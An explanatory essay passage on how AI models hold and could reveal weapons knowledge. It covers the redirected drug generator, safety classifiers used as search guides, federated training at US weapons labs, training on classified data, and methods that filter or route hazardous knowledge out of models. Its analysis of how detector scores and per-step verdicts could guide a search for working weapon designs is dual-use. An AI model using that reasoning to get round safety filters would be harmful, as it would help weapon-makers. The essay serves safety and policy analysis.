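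In less than six hours the software produced 40,000 molecules. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina told Scientific American that the process was no different from the company's usual work.

This is strong evidence that a safety model can become part of a design tool. A model used to avoid poisons already has to predict which molecules are poisonous, so the team did not have to teach the software to do that. The study is weaker evidence that the new molecules are toxic. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the team chose not to narrow down the list even by computer. King's College London describes all 40,000 as highly toxic, but for the new ones this was only a prediction. The known weapons are a partial check on the predictions, though a weaker one if the model had learned from those molecules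 or close relatives.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for finding cancer drugs, likewise concludes that the study showed how easily someone can redirect a drug generator and how many candidates the search then produces, but did not show that those candidates are toxic.

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" argues that the need to make the molecules is not much of a safeguard, because many companies synthesise chemicals to order, with few checks to stop them from making new toxic ones. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, things that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She said that regulating the software could be premature without evidence that it would help anyone to develop a weapon. Elana Fertig, a cancer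 researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

### How much a design is worth

Much of this disagreement is about whether finding a molecule is the hard part of developing a chemical weapon. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes that development as a chain that runs from choosing a method through design, manufacture and testing to use. Someone who wants to cause harm has to complete every step.

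As an invented example, suppose a group must complete five steps and has a 50% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all of them is about 3%. A tool that guaranteed success at the design step would double this to about 6%. But if the group already had a 90% chance of completing the design step, the same tool would raise its overall chance by only a ninth. A design tool therefore matters less where good designs already exist.

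For chemical weapons, Bajema and Zarka report that existing methods of making traditional agents already work, so there is little reason to look for new ones. They expect AI to bring incremental gains and stress that a promising simulation may fail in a real experiment. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubts, although a new molecule could still appeal to someone who wanted to avoid controls written for the old ones.

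The quality of the predictions also matters. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, cites a model that predicts toxicity. It averaged 87% balanced accuracy across nine kinds of test, covering 190,000 chemicals. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic chemicals that a model identifies and the share of harmless ones that it correctly labels harmless. When laboratories repeated the animal tests, the results agreed only 81% of the time on average.

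A model this good can still produce a list that is mostly mistakes. Suppose it correctly classifies 87% of toxic molecules and 87% of harmless ones, and that 40 out of 40,000 candidates are toxic. It will flag about 35 of the 40, along with about 5,200 harmless molecules. A search that steers towards high scores may produce a larger share of toxic molecules, but it may also favour harmless ones that the model wrongly scores as toxic, like the patterns that fooled image recognisers. Nobody can tell which has happened without experiments.

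There is some evidence that predictors remain useful outside the range of their training examples. Campbell and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a harmless property, how strongly a molecule prefers an oily liquid to water. They left out the molecules with the highest values, then tested the network on molecules in that range. Withholding the top 10% or 50% of the data did not make the network worse at ranking those molecules.

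A search only requires a ranking, to show which of two candidates is better. The result is consistent with the rule that a network cannot learn more about a design than its training data contain, because milder examples can contain information about extreme ones if the same chemistry governs both. But the experiment did not involve toxicity, and a model might do worse on poisons that act in a way its training examples didn't cover.

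Defenders want to predict which chemicals are harmful, as an attacker would. The OPCW advisers recommend exploring tools that predict the toxicity, stability and other properties of chemicals related to known weapons, so that inspectors can prepare for new threats. They also acknowledge that someone could in principle use models built for safety screening to look for harmful chemicals.

### Predicting a property and recognising a topic

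An engineer might have a computer model that predicts how much weight a proposed bridge will carry. Combined with a program that generates bridge designs, the model can help the engineer find a strong bridge, or a saboteur find a weak one. CLIP can also help search for bridges, but the search will produce a picture. The picture may be completely convincing even if the bridge in it would fall down, because CLIP scores how well the picture matches a description, not how strong the structure is.

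Suppose a document describes a device whose design involves 20 two-way choices, and only one combination works. All 1,048,576 versions of the document are about the same topic, so a detector that responds only to topic will flag every one. Its answers don't show which version works. Testing more versions won't help, and neither will replacing the yes-or-no answers with graded scores, because every version will get the same score.

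Anthropic's nuclear conversation classifier is probably closer to a topic detector than to a property predictor, since the company built it from warning signs rather than from designs. DNA screening by exact matching does identify hazards, but it gives only yes-or-no answers. There are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of 30 letters, so random guesses are very unlikely to match any particular one on the list.

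Likewise, a controller can help with a design only if its predictions depend on the features the designer wants to choose. A controller that can predict a tank's temperature for any heater setting could help someone search for a good setting, but not for a better tank, because it can't score a tank with thicker walls. A simulator that takes wall thickness as an input could score that tank.

A real topic detector might respond to accuracy as well as topic. Experts tend to write both the most alarming documents and the most accurate ones, so a detector trained on their writing might give accurate details slightly higher scores. A search guided by those scores could then favour accurate details. The size of this effect would depend on the training examples. If developers labelled accurate and inaccurate documents alike as concerning, training would do little to teach the network the difference.

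A topic detector could also help by sorting what a language model produces. Suppose one in 100 of the model's documents is about a certain device, and one in 100 of those describes a version that works. Someone who picks documents at random will find a working design once in 10,000 tries on average. A perfect topic detector improves this to once in 100, but no further. The person could have got the same improvement by asking the model to write about the device. The knowledge that makes one in 100 of the designs work is in the language model, so that is the part to worry about.

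### Detectors that judge whether instructions are correct

Some text detectors do more than recognise a topic. If a detector's score depends on whether a set of instructions would work, it is a property predictor, even if its developers call it a content filter. There are good reasons to want one. A filter that blocked only accurate instructions would not trouble novelists or history teachers. People who test chatbots for dangerous knowledge also need a way to mark the answers.

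Such a detector can recognise correct answers that a generator fails to give, as Gekhman and colleagues' classifier did with ordinary facts. But someone had to supply the right answer for the classifier to rank. A good detector is therefore of limited use with a generator that almost never produces a right answer, but it could be valuable with a slightly better generator.

A detector helps far more with design when its verdicts are detailed. Suppose that instructions have 20 steps and that a generator offers ten versions of each step, one of them correct. If the detector judges only the complete instructions, checking all 10²⁰ combinations at a million a second would take about three million years. If it marks each step separately, ten tries are enough, because each try can test a new version of every step. This assumes that whether one step is right doesn't depend on the others, which is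 often false in practice, but the difference would remain large even if some steps interacted.

A correctness detector is also limited by what its developers knew. If experts labelled the training examples by reading them, the detector has learned to predict the experts' opinions. It may be reliable for designs like those the experts understood, but little better than guessing for new ones. It may also give high scores to instructions that merely sound competent. Still, someone had to collect and label accurate instructions to train it, so its weights may hold design knowledge that a topic detector's training examples never contained.

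Developers can reduce the risk by showing users only whether the system has blocked a request, limiting the number of tries and protecting the weights. The 2022 study proposed similar measures for drug-design software, including checks on users' credentials and a cap on how many molecules each user can generate. For many filters, a topic detector will be enough. It will block more harmless conversations than a detector that judges correctness, but someone who steals it will gain much less.

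## General-purpose AI models in weapons work

Developers choose much of what a detector learns about weapons. A general-purpose language model, such as a chatbot that an army might connect to a gun turret, has learned from an enormous range of text before anyone puts it to a particular use.

An investigator assessing such a model's knowledge of how to build weapons has to separate what is in its weights, what people give it while it works, and what it can infer from both.

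### Weights, documents and reasoning

A general-purpose AI model used in weapons work is like a doctor who fills in at a hospital for a week. The doctor brings years of medical training, reads the patients' files, and works out diagnoses that appear in neither the textbooks nor the files. When the doctor leaves, the hospital keeps the files but has no way to remove the doctor's training.

A language model's weights correspond to the doctor's training. The files correspond to its *context*, the text it receives while working, including the user's question and any attached documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the question. Brian Raymond, who runs the data company Unstructured, argues in The News' *Can AI protect classified data?* that this helps defence agencies keep strict access controls, because analysts can retrieve only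 what their jobs require. Using the documents doesn't change the model's weights, but a log of the conversation may still contain the secret text after it ends.

Reasoning is harder to assess. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum. They also note that people can get a model to produce almost any text, so producing a text doesn't prove that the model's weights stored it.

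A model that has never received any data about a particular warhead cannot deduce its exact dimensions, but it might be able to work out some other design from published physics. The data processing inequality rules out the deduction but not the new design, because the physics is in the training data. Similarly, a good engineer could work out how to build a safe from general facts about steel and locks, but could not deduce the combination of a neighbour's safe, because the neighbour could have chosen any number.

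A general-purpose model may also combine the documents it is given with what it learned in training. For example, a language model that orders a weapon's spare parts might have learned from public catalogues what each part does, so it could infer something about the weapon from the orders. It would need both the orders and that information, so a program that held only the catalogue numbers could not make the same inference.

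### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, has run OpenAI's models on a supercomputer called Venado. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network in 2025 and in August of that year was using it to run o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two American weapons laboratories, share the machine. The planned work included studying how plutonium ages and making sure there are effective guardrails against biological threats.

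OpenAI trained o3 before Los Alamos installed it. If the laboratory runs the model without training it further, the weights gain no information about American warheads, and the secrets reach the model through its context. The classified network then protects what researchers type and what the model works out from it. It does little to protect the general knowledge in the weights, which OpenAI's ordinary customers could already use except where the company's safeguards stopped them.

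Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, said the agency's uses of AI included analysing diagnostic data, improving experimental designs and running facilities. If o3 did all these jobs, the copy that helped to run a facility would have the same knowledge as the copy that helped to design an experiment, and the two would differ only in the documents they were given.

Some planned uses are closer to operating or guarding a weapon. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes work at Sandia on AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. A general language model used for these tasks would still have all its background knowledge.

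CSIS also warns that the weights of unreleased models are valuable targets for foreign spies. A spy who stole the weights of a model that had processed secret documents without being trained on them would get a commercial secret but not the documents. Once a laboratory trains the model on its own data, stealing the weights also becomes a way to steal nuclear knowledge.

### Three laboratories and one set of weights

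The three weapons laboratories have trained a shared prototype called Chandler, after a city in Arizona that lies roughly between them. Each has data that it cannot easily give to the others. They used *federated learning*, which trains a single model on data kept in several places. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes the method, which works roughly like this:

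1. Each laboratory starts with the same model and trains its copy on its own data.
2. The laboratories exchange their new weights, but not the data.
3. Software averages the weights into a single model. If one weight is 0.9 at Los Alamos, 1.2 at Livermore and 1.5 at Sandia, the shared model's weight is 1.2.
4. Each laboratory receives the averaged model and trains it again.

The project started with models already trained on public text. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) lists versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Any weapons knowledge in Chandler could therefore have come from Meta's training or from the laboratories' training.

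Carlson explains that the difficulty of sharing the data also limits retrieval, since a search program can't provide a document that the reader's laboratory isn't allowed to have. Training avoids this limit by putting knowledge from the documents into the model's weights. This makes Chandler useful, but it also makes its weights sensitive.

Exchanging weights also reveals something about the data behind them. In the example above, Los Alamos knows its own weight, 0.9, and the average, 1.2. It can calculate that the other two weights add up to 2.7, but not how much each laboratory contributed. Knowing this sum is far less revealing than reading the other laboratories' files, but the sum depends on those files, and the laboratories exchange billions of such numbers in every round. They signed a memorandum of understanding before sharing them.

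Chandler's job is also closer to design than a guard's or an operator's. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the project is meant to shorten each cycle of nuclear deterrent modernisation, which takes more than a decade. Chandler's developers will not be surprised if it turns out to hold design knowledge.

According to Sandia Lab News, one goal for future research is to make sure that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it." Morris and colleagues similarly distinguish *unintended memorisation*, information about the particular examples a model trained on, from *generalisation*, information about the process that produced them.

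Meeting this goal would protect the documents better than it would protect the secrets. Suppose a bakery trains a network on records of 500 loaves, each listing the amounts of flour and water and a score for taste. The network could be unable to reproduce any of the records and still have learned the best ratio of flour to water, which is the bakery's secret. Similarly, a model could be unable to repeat any report on plutonium and still have learned how plutonium ages.

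Carlson calls the department's data proprietary, which doesn't necessarily mean classified. But Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA programme that paid for Chandler, told Sandia Lab News that the agency would need to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. Hammond called federated training a critical tool for this.

### How much fits in the weights

Morris and colleagues' estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter gives a rough idea of how much more a general model can hold than a small controller. A controller with 50,000 parameters could store

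50,000 × 3.6 = 180,000 bits, or about 22 kilobytes

This is about seven pages of plain text. A language model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or more than a million pages.

The estimate comes from language models, so it is only illustrative for a controller. Morris and colleagues tested some very small networks, the smallest of which had about 80,000 parameters and stored 4.2 bits per parameter at full numerical precision. But that network was also a language model, and it memorised random sequences of symbols, whereas a controller learns from sensor readings and may have a quite different structure.

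The figure also depends on what a network has to memorise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 bits per parameter when networks had to memorise random labels. That study treats its measurements as amounts that the networks did store, not as the most they could ever store. The table applies both estimates to the controller and to the three sizes of Llama that Carlson lists:

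| Network | At 0.78 bits per parameter | At 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, 50,000 parameters | 5 kilobytes | 22 kilobytes |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 98 megabytes | 450 megabytes |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 780 megabytes | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 6.8 gigabytes | 32 gigabytes |

The two estimates differ by a factor of almost five, but under either one, even the smallest Llama could hold thousands of times as much information as the controller. Limited capacity is therefore some reassurance that a tiny controller doesn't know how to build the weapon, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a language model.

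Even a large model can't store all of its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about one part in 2,000 of that, or somewhat more if it compressed the text well. In their experiments, models memorised particular examples until their storage was full, then increasingly replaced them with general patterns. So a fact that appears in hundreds of physics textbooks is probably more likely to remain in the weights than one from an obscure report.

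Memorisation becomes more likely when a laboratory trains an existing model on its own files. A collection of 10,000 pages takes up only about 30 megabytes, which would fit into even the smallest Llama several times over. Much of the model's capacity is already in use, and training might overwrite some of what it learned earlier, but the files would not be too large for it to memorise.

### The plan to train on classified data

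In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that models already worked on classified networks, for instance to analyse targets in Iran, but only read secret material to answer questions. The planned training would put material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights.

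The training would take place in secure data centres on copies of the companies' models. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. A defence official said the department would first test the method on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy at Google and OpenAI, saw little risk that the information would reach the public, because the models would be for military use only. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, he worried that people could receive information above their clearance if the whole department used the same model.

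A search program can check a reader's clearance before it fetches a document. Information learned in training can't be restricted this way, because every user's question passes through the same network. Suppose a model has learned from both maintenance manuals and Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information. An officer allowed to see only the manuals could ask about storing a weapon and get an answer that draws on the designs. The officer might not realise that part of the answer was secret.

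The department could train a separate model for each level of clearance, or restrict a model to people who may see everything in its training data. Either option would be less convenient than one model for everyone. The department could also filter the model's answers, but the filter would have to detect secrets that the model had reworded, and its developers might have to train it on those secrets.

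Since March the Pentagon has greatly expanded its use of general-purpose models. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks, as Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. In July, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in a letter that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on how it could use these tools.

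In late August the department added a military version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, which had already attracted 1.7 million users. According to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026), OpenAI says that data on this platform stay within the government's systems and aren't used to train its public or commercial models. The department is developing its classified tools separately.

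Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies'. Anthropic had refused to allow certain uses connected with mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The software that changed models included Palantir's military system Maven, and Maven's users could now choose between ChatGPT and Grok. Maven did the same job after the switch, but its background knowledge probably changed, because different companies had trained the models on different data.

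As far as is publicly known, training on classified data had not begun by autumn 2026. Congress has meanwhile addressed how agencies test outside models. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* summarises a provision that requires the intelligence agencies to have testing standards for publicly available models in classified environments.

The Pentagon also wanted models that refuse fewer requests. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) published a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this clause was in the contract they signed, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

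A model's refusal to describe an explosive doesn't show that it lacks the information, which may be stored in its weights. A version that refuses fewer requests could therefore give its users more weapons knowledge than the public version, even if both contain the same information.

In October the Pentagon started a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the department's memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". A system that decides which documents are secret acts as a guard, but it may need a great deal of sensitive information to do so. Human reviewers use classification guides, which specify the facts that are secret. Officials can withdraw these guides if the AI system receives them as documents, but if its developers train it on them, anyone who obtains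 the weights may be able to recover part of their contents.

### Whether public text is enough

Training on secret data would matter less if a model could already learn how to design a weapon from public text. For skilled people, public text seems to have been enough as early as the 1960s. In 1964 the laboratory at Livermore began the *Nth Country Experiment* to find out how easily one more country could design a bomb. It hired young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified information. They finished in 1967 after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

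The experiment ended with a design on paper, so it did not show that the physicists could have obtained the material or built a working weapon. They also had technical support and years of training in physics. But the result is good evidence that a design doesn't have to come from a secret document, and public knowledge has grown since 1967.

Zhang and Henderson describe two later cases in *AI "Born Secret"?*. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, produced a bomb design from public sources, and the government classified it. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb using interviews and published material, and the government sued to stop a magazine from printing it. These cases are weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment because they show only that officials thought the work was sensitive, not that either design would have worked.

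A language model might not be able to do what the physicists did. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, has questioned the assumption that dangerous nuclear abilities will emerge as models improve. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper by Khlaaf and colleagues, argues that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, and that this is why AI companies work with armed forces to train their models further on military data. If so, a model that has never been trained on nuclear secrets should not become able to design a nuclear weapon merely by getting larger.

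Anthropic is more cautious and holds that developers should watch for such abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reports that, when the company announced its nuclear classifier, it argued that more capable models might give users dangerous technical knowledge. That possibility is a reason to keep checking models, but it doesn't show that any model has the ability.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as outside the training data. The exact dimensions of an American warhead are outside it if nothing published reveals them. A workable weapon design may not be, because the physicists at Livermore produced one by combining public facts. The claim in *Mind the Gap* is also too strong as a general rule, because the models of 2026 can solve problems whose answers appear nowhere in their training text. The claim is more convincing for secret measurements and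 for practical skills that nobody has written down.

*Mind the Gap* allows that military abilities may come from data that general models already contain. It focuses mainly on surveillance and targeting, for which personal information in the training data could be useful. This also supports the distinction between a model's role and its knowledge, since a company can train a model for office work and still give it information that helps an army find people.

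The safety tests that companies publish only partly answer the question. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon describes its model's scores on tests of hazardous knowledge as typical of leading language models. It also found that Nova 2.0 Lite handled dangerous questions more safely than an earlier model, Nova Premier. A general-purpose model with no weapons role can therefore have a typical amount of hazardous knowledge and still be relatively unlikely to share it.

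Amazon assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so its overall conclusion is a poor guide to nuclear design, and Anthropic's card of September 2026 has no section on nuclear tests. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that general models know some things useful to a weapon-maker. Outsiders still don't know whether any of them can produce a sound nuclear design, partly because the people best able to judge the models' answers are not free to publish what they find.

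### When weights become secret

American law could treat a model's weights as a nuclear secret even if its developers used only public text, because the "born classified" rule applies to weapon designs no matter who produces them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A file of weights is in electronic form, so its legal status seems to depend on whether it contains or reveals such information.

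That wording is hard to apply to neural networks. The regulation covers matter that contains a secret as well as matter that reveals one, and a network's weights can contain a fact that nobody is able to extract. On a strict reading, a company might possess a secret that nobody, including the company, could find.

Zhang and Henderson put more emphasis on whether people can retrieve the information. They suggest that if a company publishes a model's weights and users can get nuclear secrets out of them, the weights may be born secret. If the company keeps the weights private and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret. They also suggest that only the weights responsible for the nuclear information might be secret. That would be hard to apply, because training doesn't put each fact in a separate place, and the same weights may also help the model answer questions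 about cooking.

The procedure for deciding whether a design is secret is also unclear. Under the regulations, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed secret until the Department of Energy's director of classification decides. If private people generate the information without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing. A company whose chatbot produced a plausible design would need an official to tell it whether the design was secret, but sending the design to an ordinary office to ask could itself be a violation.

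A further difficulty is *classification by compilation*, which lets officials classify a collection of facts because together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. The government made a similar argument against Morland's article. It accepted that the information was publicly available, but said the danger came from combining concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. The court granted a preliminary injunction against publication, although Zhang and Henderson note that the decision doesn't bind other courts.

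Morland's article was sensitive because he had selected the relevant facts and connected them. Training a language model brings together far more facts than he did, but the public internet also contains all of those facts, and nobody proposes to classify it. A general model usually selects and connects the relevant facts only when it answers a question, which is a reason to treat the answer, rather than the weights, as the secret. The case for classifying the weights is stronger if a developer has trained the model on a chosen set of papers about weapons, because the developer selected the material before anyone asked a question.

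In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the handling of government secrets, published a notice on using AI with classified information. ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into a system connected to the internet or to any other network not approved for it. The notice advises agencies to consult their security and technology officials before allowing classified information on any AI system, but it doesn't set a classification level for the weights of a model trained on such information.

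The notice is also based on the executive orders for ordinary national security secrets and sensitive unclassified information. Restricted Data, which include nuclear weapon designs, fall under separate rules in the Atomic Energy Act that were written long before language models existed.

The notice distinguishes "open" AI systems, which may keep learning from their users and surroundings, from "closed" ones, which stay the same unless their developers change them. Its examples of closed systems include models that receive no updates after training. A model trained on thousands of secret reports and not updated afterward would count as closed, even though its weights would still contain what it learned from the reports.

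## Keeping or taking dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer who doesn't want a model's weights to hold secrets can try to build a capable model without them. The developer can leave the secrets out of the training data, confine them to a part of the model that is later deleted, or remove them from the trained model. Training the model not to reveal the secrets leaves them in the weights.

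Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of an AI model's training data, steer it into particular weights during training and then delete those weights, try to remove it from the finished model, or train the model to refuse requests for it. In experiments so far, methods that act earlier have generally kept the knowledge out more reliably, but they require developers to decide sooner what the model should not know.

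### Filtering the training data

*Data filtering* means removing documents on a dangerous subject before training a model. A model cannot learn a fact from data that contain no information about it, so the hard part is finding the documents to remove among hundreds of millions.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model learned from 550 billion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words into which a model divides text. The team wanted to keep out biology related to biological weapons. For safety they used a stand-in, a body of published research that is close to the dangerous material but fairly harmless. The filter had two stages:

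1. A program checked every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had drawn from relevant research papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data.
2. A small classifier read the documents that the list had flagged and returned the harmless ones.

The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged. This cut 8.42% of the documents from pretraining, the long first phase of training, and 9.36% from the final phase, which uses more specialised text. The "weak filter" worked the same way in pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

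The researchers then tested the models in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, a model saw all four answers together. In the completion test, it judged each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them for clues. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Training data | Stand-in for dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Stand-in for dangerous knowledge, completion | General knowledge and reasoning, average |
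|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering reduced the completion scores to roughly the level of guessing and barely affected general knowledge. The multiple-choice scores fell less. Some of the remaining score may come from skill at spotting likely answers, but the test can't rule out that the model kept some of the knowledge.

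Even the fullest version of the filter, with the classifier in both phases, added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The larger drawback was that filtering also removed irrelevant text. In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

The filtered models also substantially resisted learning the missing material afterwards, through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it. That is more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with the equipment to run 100 steps could run 10,000 without much more difficulty. They suspect that collecting good training material would be harder than running the training.

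Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that people give it. The filtered models answered questions well when the team gave them research abstracts containing the answers. Similarly, a model that advises mechanics could know nothing about a weapon's design until someone pasted in the drawings. This can be useful, because a company could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and let only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it.

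### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic tried a filter that covered nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that it lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

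(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7, or about 33%

of the score above guessing. Two thirds of it survived. The unfiltered model also knew little of the material to begin with, which makes it hard to predict how much the filter would remove from a stronger model.

The filter covered nuclear weapons, but the result is almost no evidence of how much nuclear knowledge the filter removed, because the questions came from WMDP, a public test that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

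The classifier that did best on artificial test documents was a large language model with written instructions. But when Chen and colleagues used it to double-check the documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the resulting filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suggest that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

### Filtering words within a document

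If a newspaper article about greenhouses contains one sentence about disease, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, which is closely related. One version let the model read the medical words but did not train it to predict them, and the other replaced them with a blank marker.

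The effect grew with the size of the model. Replacing the words left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The models with word-level filtering scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse in biology and no worse in unrelated subjects.

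Rathi and Radford also found that a model can recognise a subject it has hardly learned. They trained a simple classifier to tell medical words from other words using a model's internal activity. The classifier worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models. After refusal training, models trained on text with blanks in place of medical words refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions.

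This suggests that a developer could build a detector on a language model that lacks the knowledge the detector guards against. Such a detector would probably be crude. The filtered models were much worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, and Rathi and Radford suspect that these models mainly separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A nuclear detector has to make finer distinctions, such as between a question about reactor safety and one about a bomb.

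### Steering a subject into weights that can be deleted

All filters miss some documents. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to limit the harm this does. Training normally adjusts all of a model's weights using a *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. Gradient routing controls which weights each text can change, so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in one part of the network.

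Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called *selective gradient masking*. It works like this:

1. The developers reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model reads text labelled as belonging to that subject, the algorithm calculates changes for all the weights but applies only those in the reserved part.
3. When the model reads text labelled as safe, the developers switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
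4. When the model reads text that nobody has confidently labelled, all the weights learn as usual.
5. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

The original version of gradient routing blocked the learning signal partway through the network, which disturbed the changes to other weights and still let some of the unwanted subject through. Selective masking completes the whole calculation and then discards the unwanted changes.

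The team tested how much knowledge escaped by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. One model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, and after the deletion it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000. The researchers call the ratio of these numbers *leakage*:

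965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

In the largest model in this test, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more. With data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because a model learns from everything the filter misses.

Leakage was low because the reserved part of the model also learned from unlabelled Spanish text. Once it had begun to specialise in Spanish, further Spanish text changed it much more than English text did.

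Spanish is easier to separate from English than weapons science is from other science. In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, selective masking removed more biology than either of two filters. Masking needed about 5–6% more computing to match the general performance of an ordinary model. Leakage fell as the models grew, which is encouraging, but the models were tiny by 2026 standards, so this is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

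### One model for users with different permissions

Sometimes a developer wants to keep the knowledge available to only some users. The Pentagon would face this problem if it trained models on classified data, and a separate model for each clearance level would be expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, called GRAM. GRAM adds small modules to each layer of a network, one for each restricted subject, next to a large core that is always on. When the model trains on text about a subject, that subject's module is on and learns from it. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off for each user.

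The GRAM experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, while filtering would require a separate run for each. In the main comparison, which used five combinations, GRAM closely matched the filtered models using a fifth of the computing.

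Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject by how much of its training an ordinary model would need to predict text on that subject equally well, so a score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model. When half of the training text had no labels, filtered models still scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, while GRAM scored 0.60 with the modules off. Much of what helps a model predict a physics paper is ordinary English, so a model can score well above 0 without knowing the physics.

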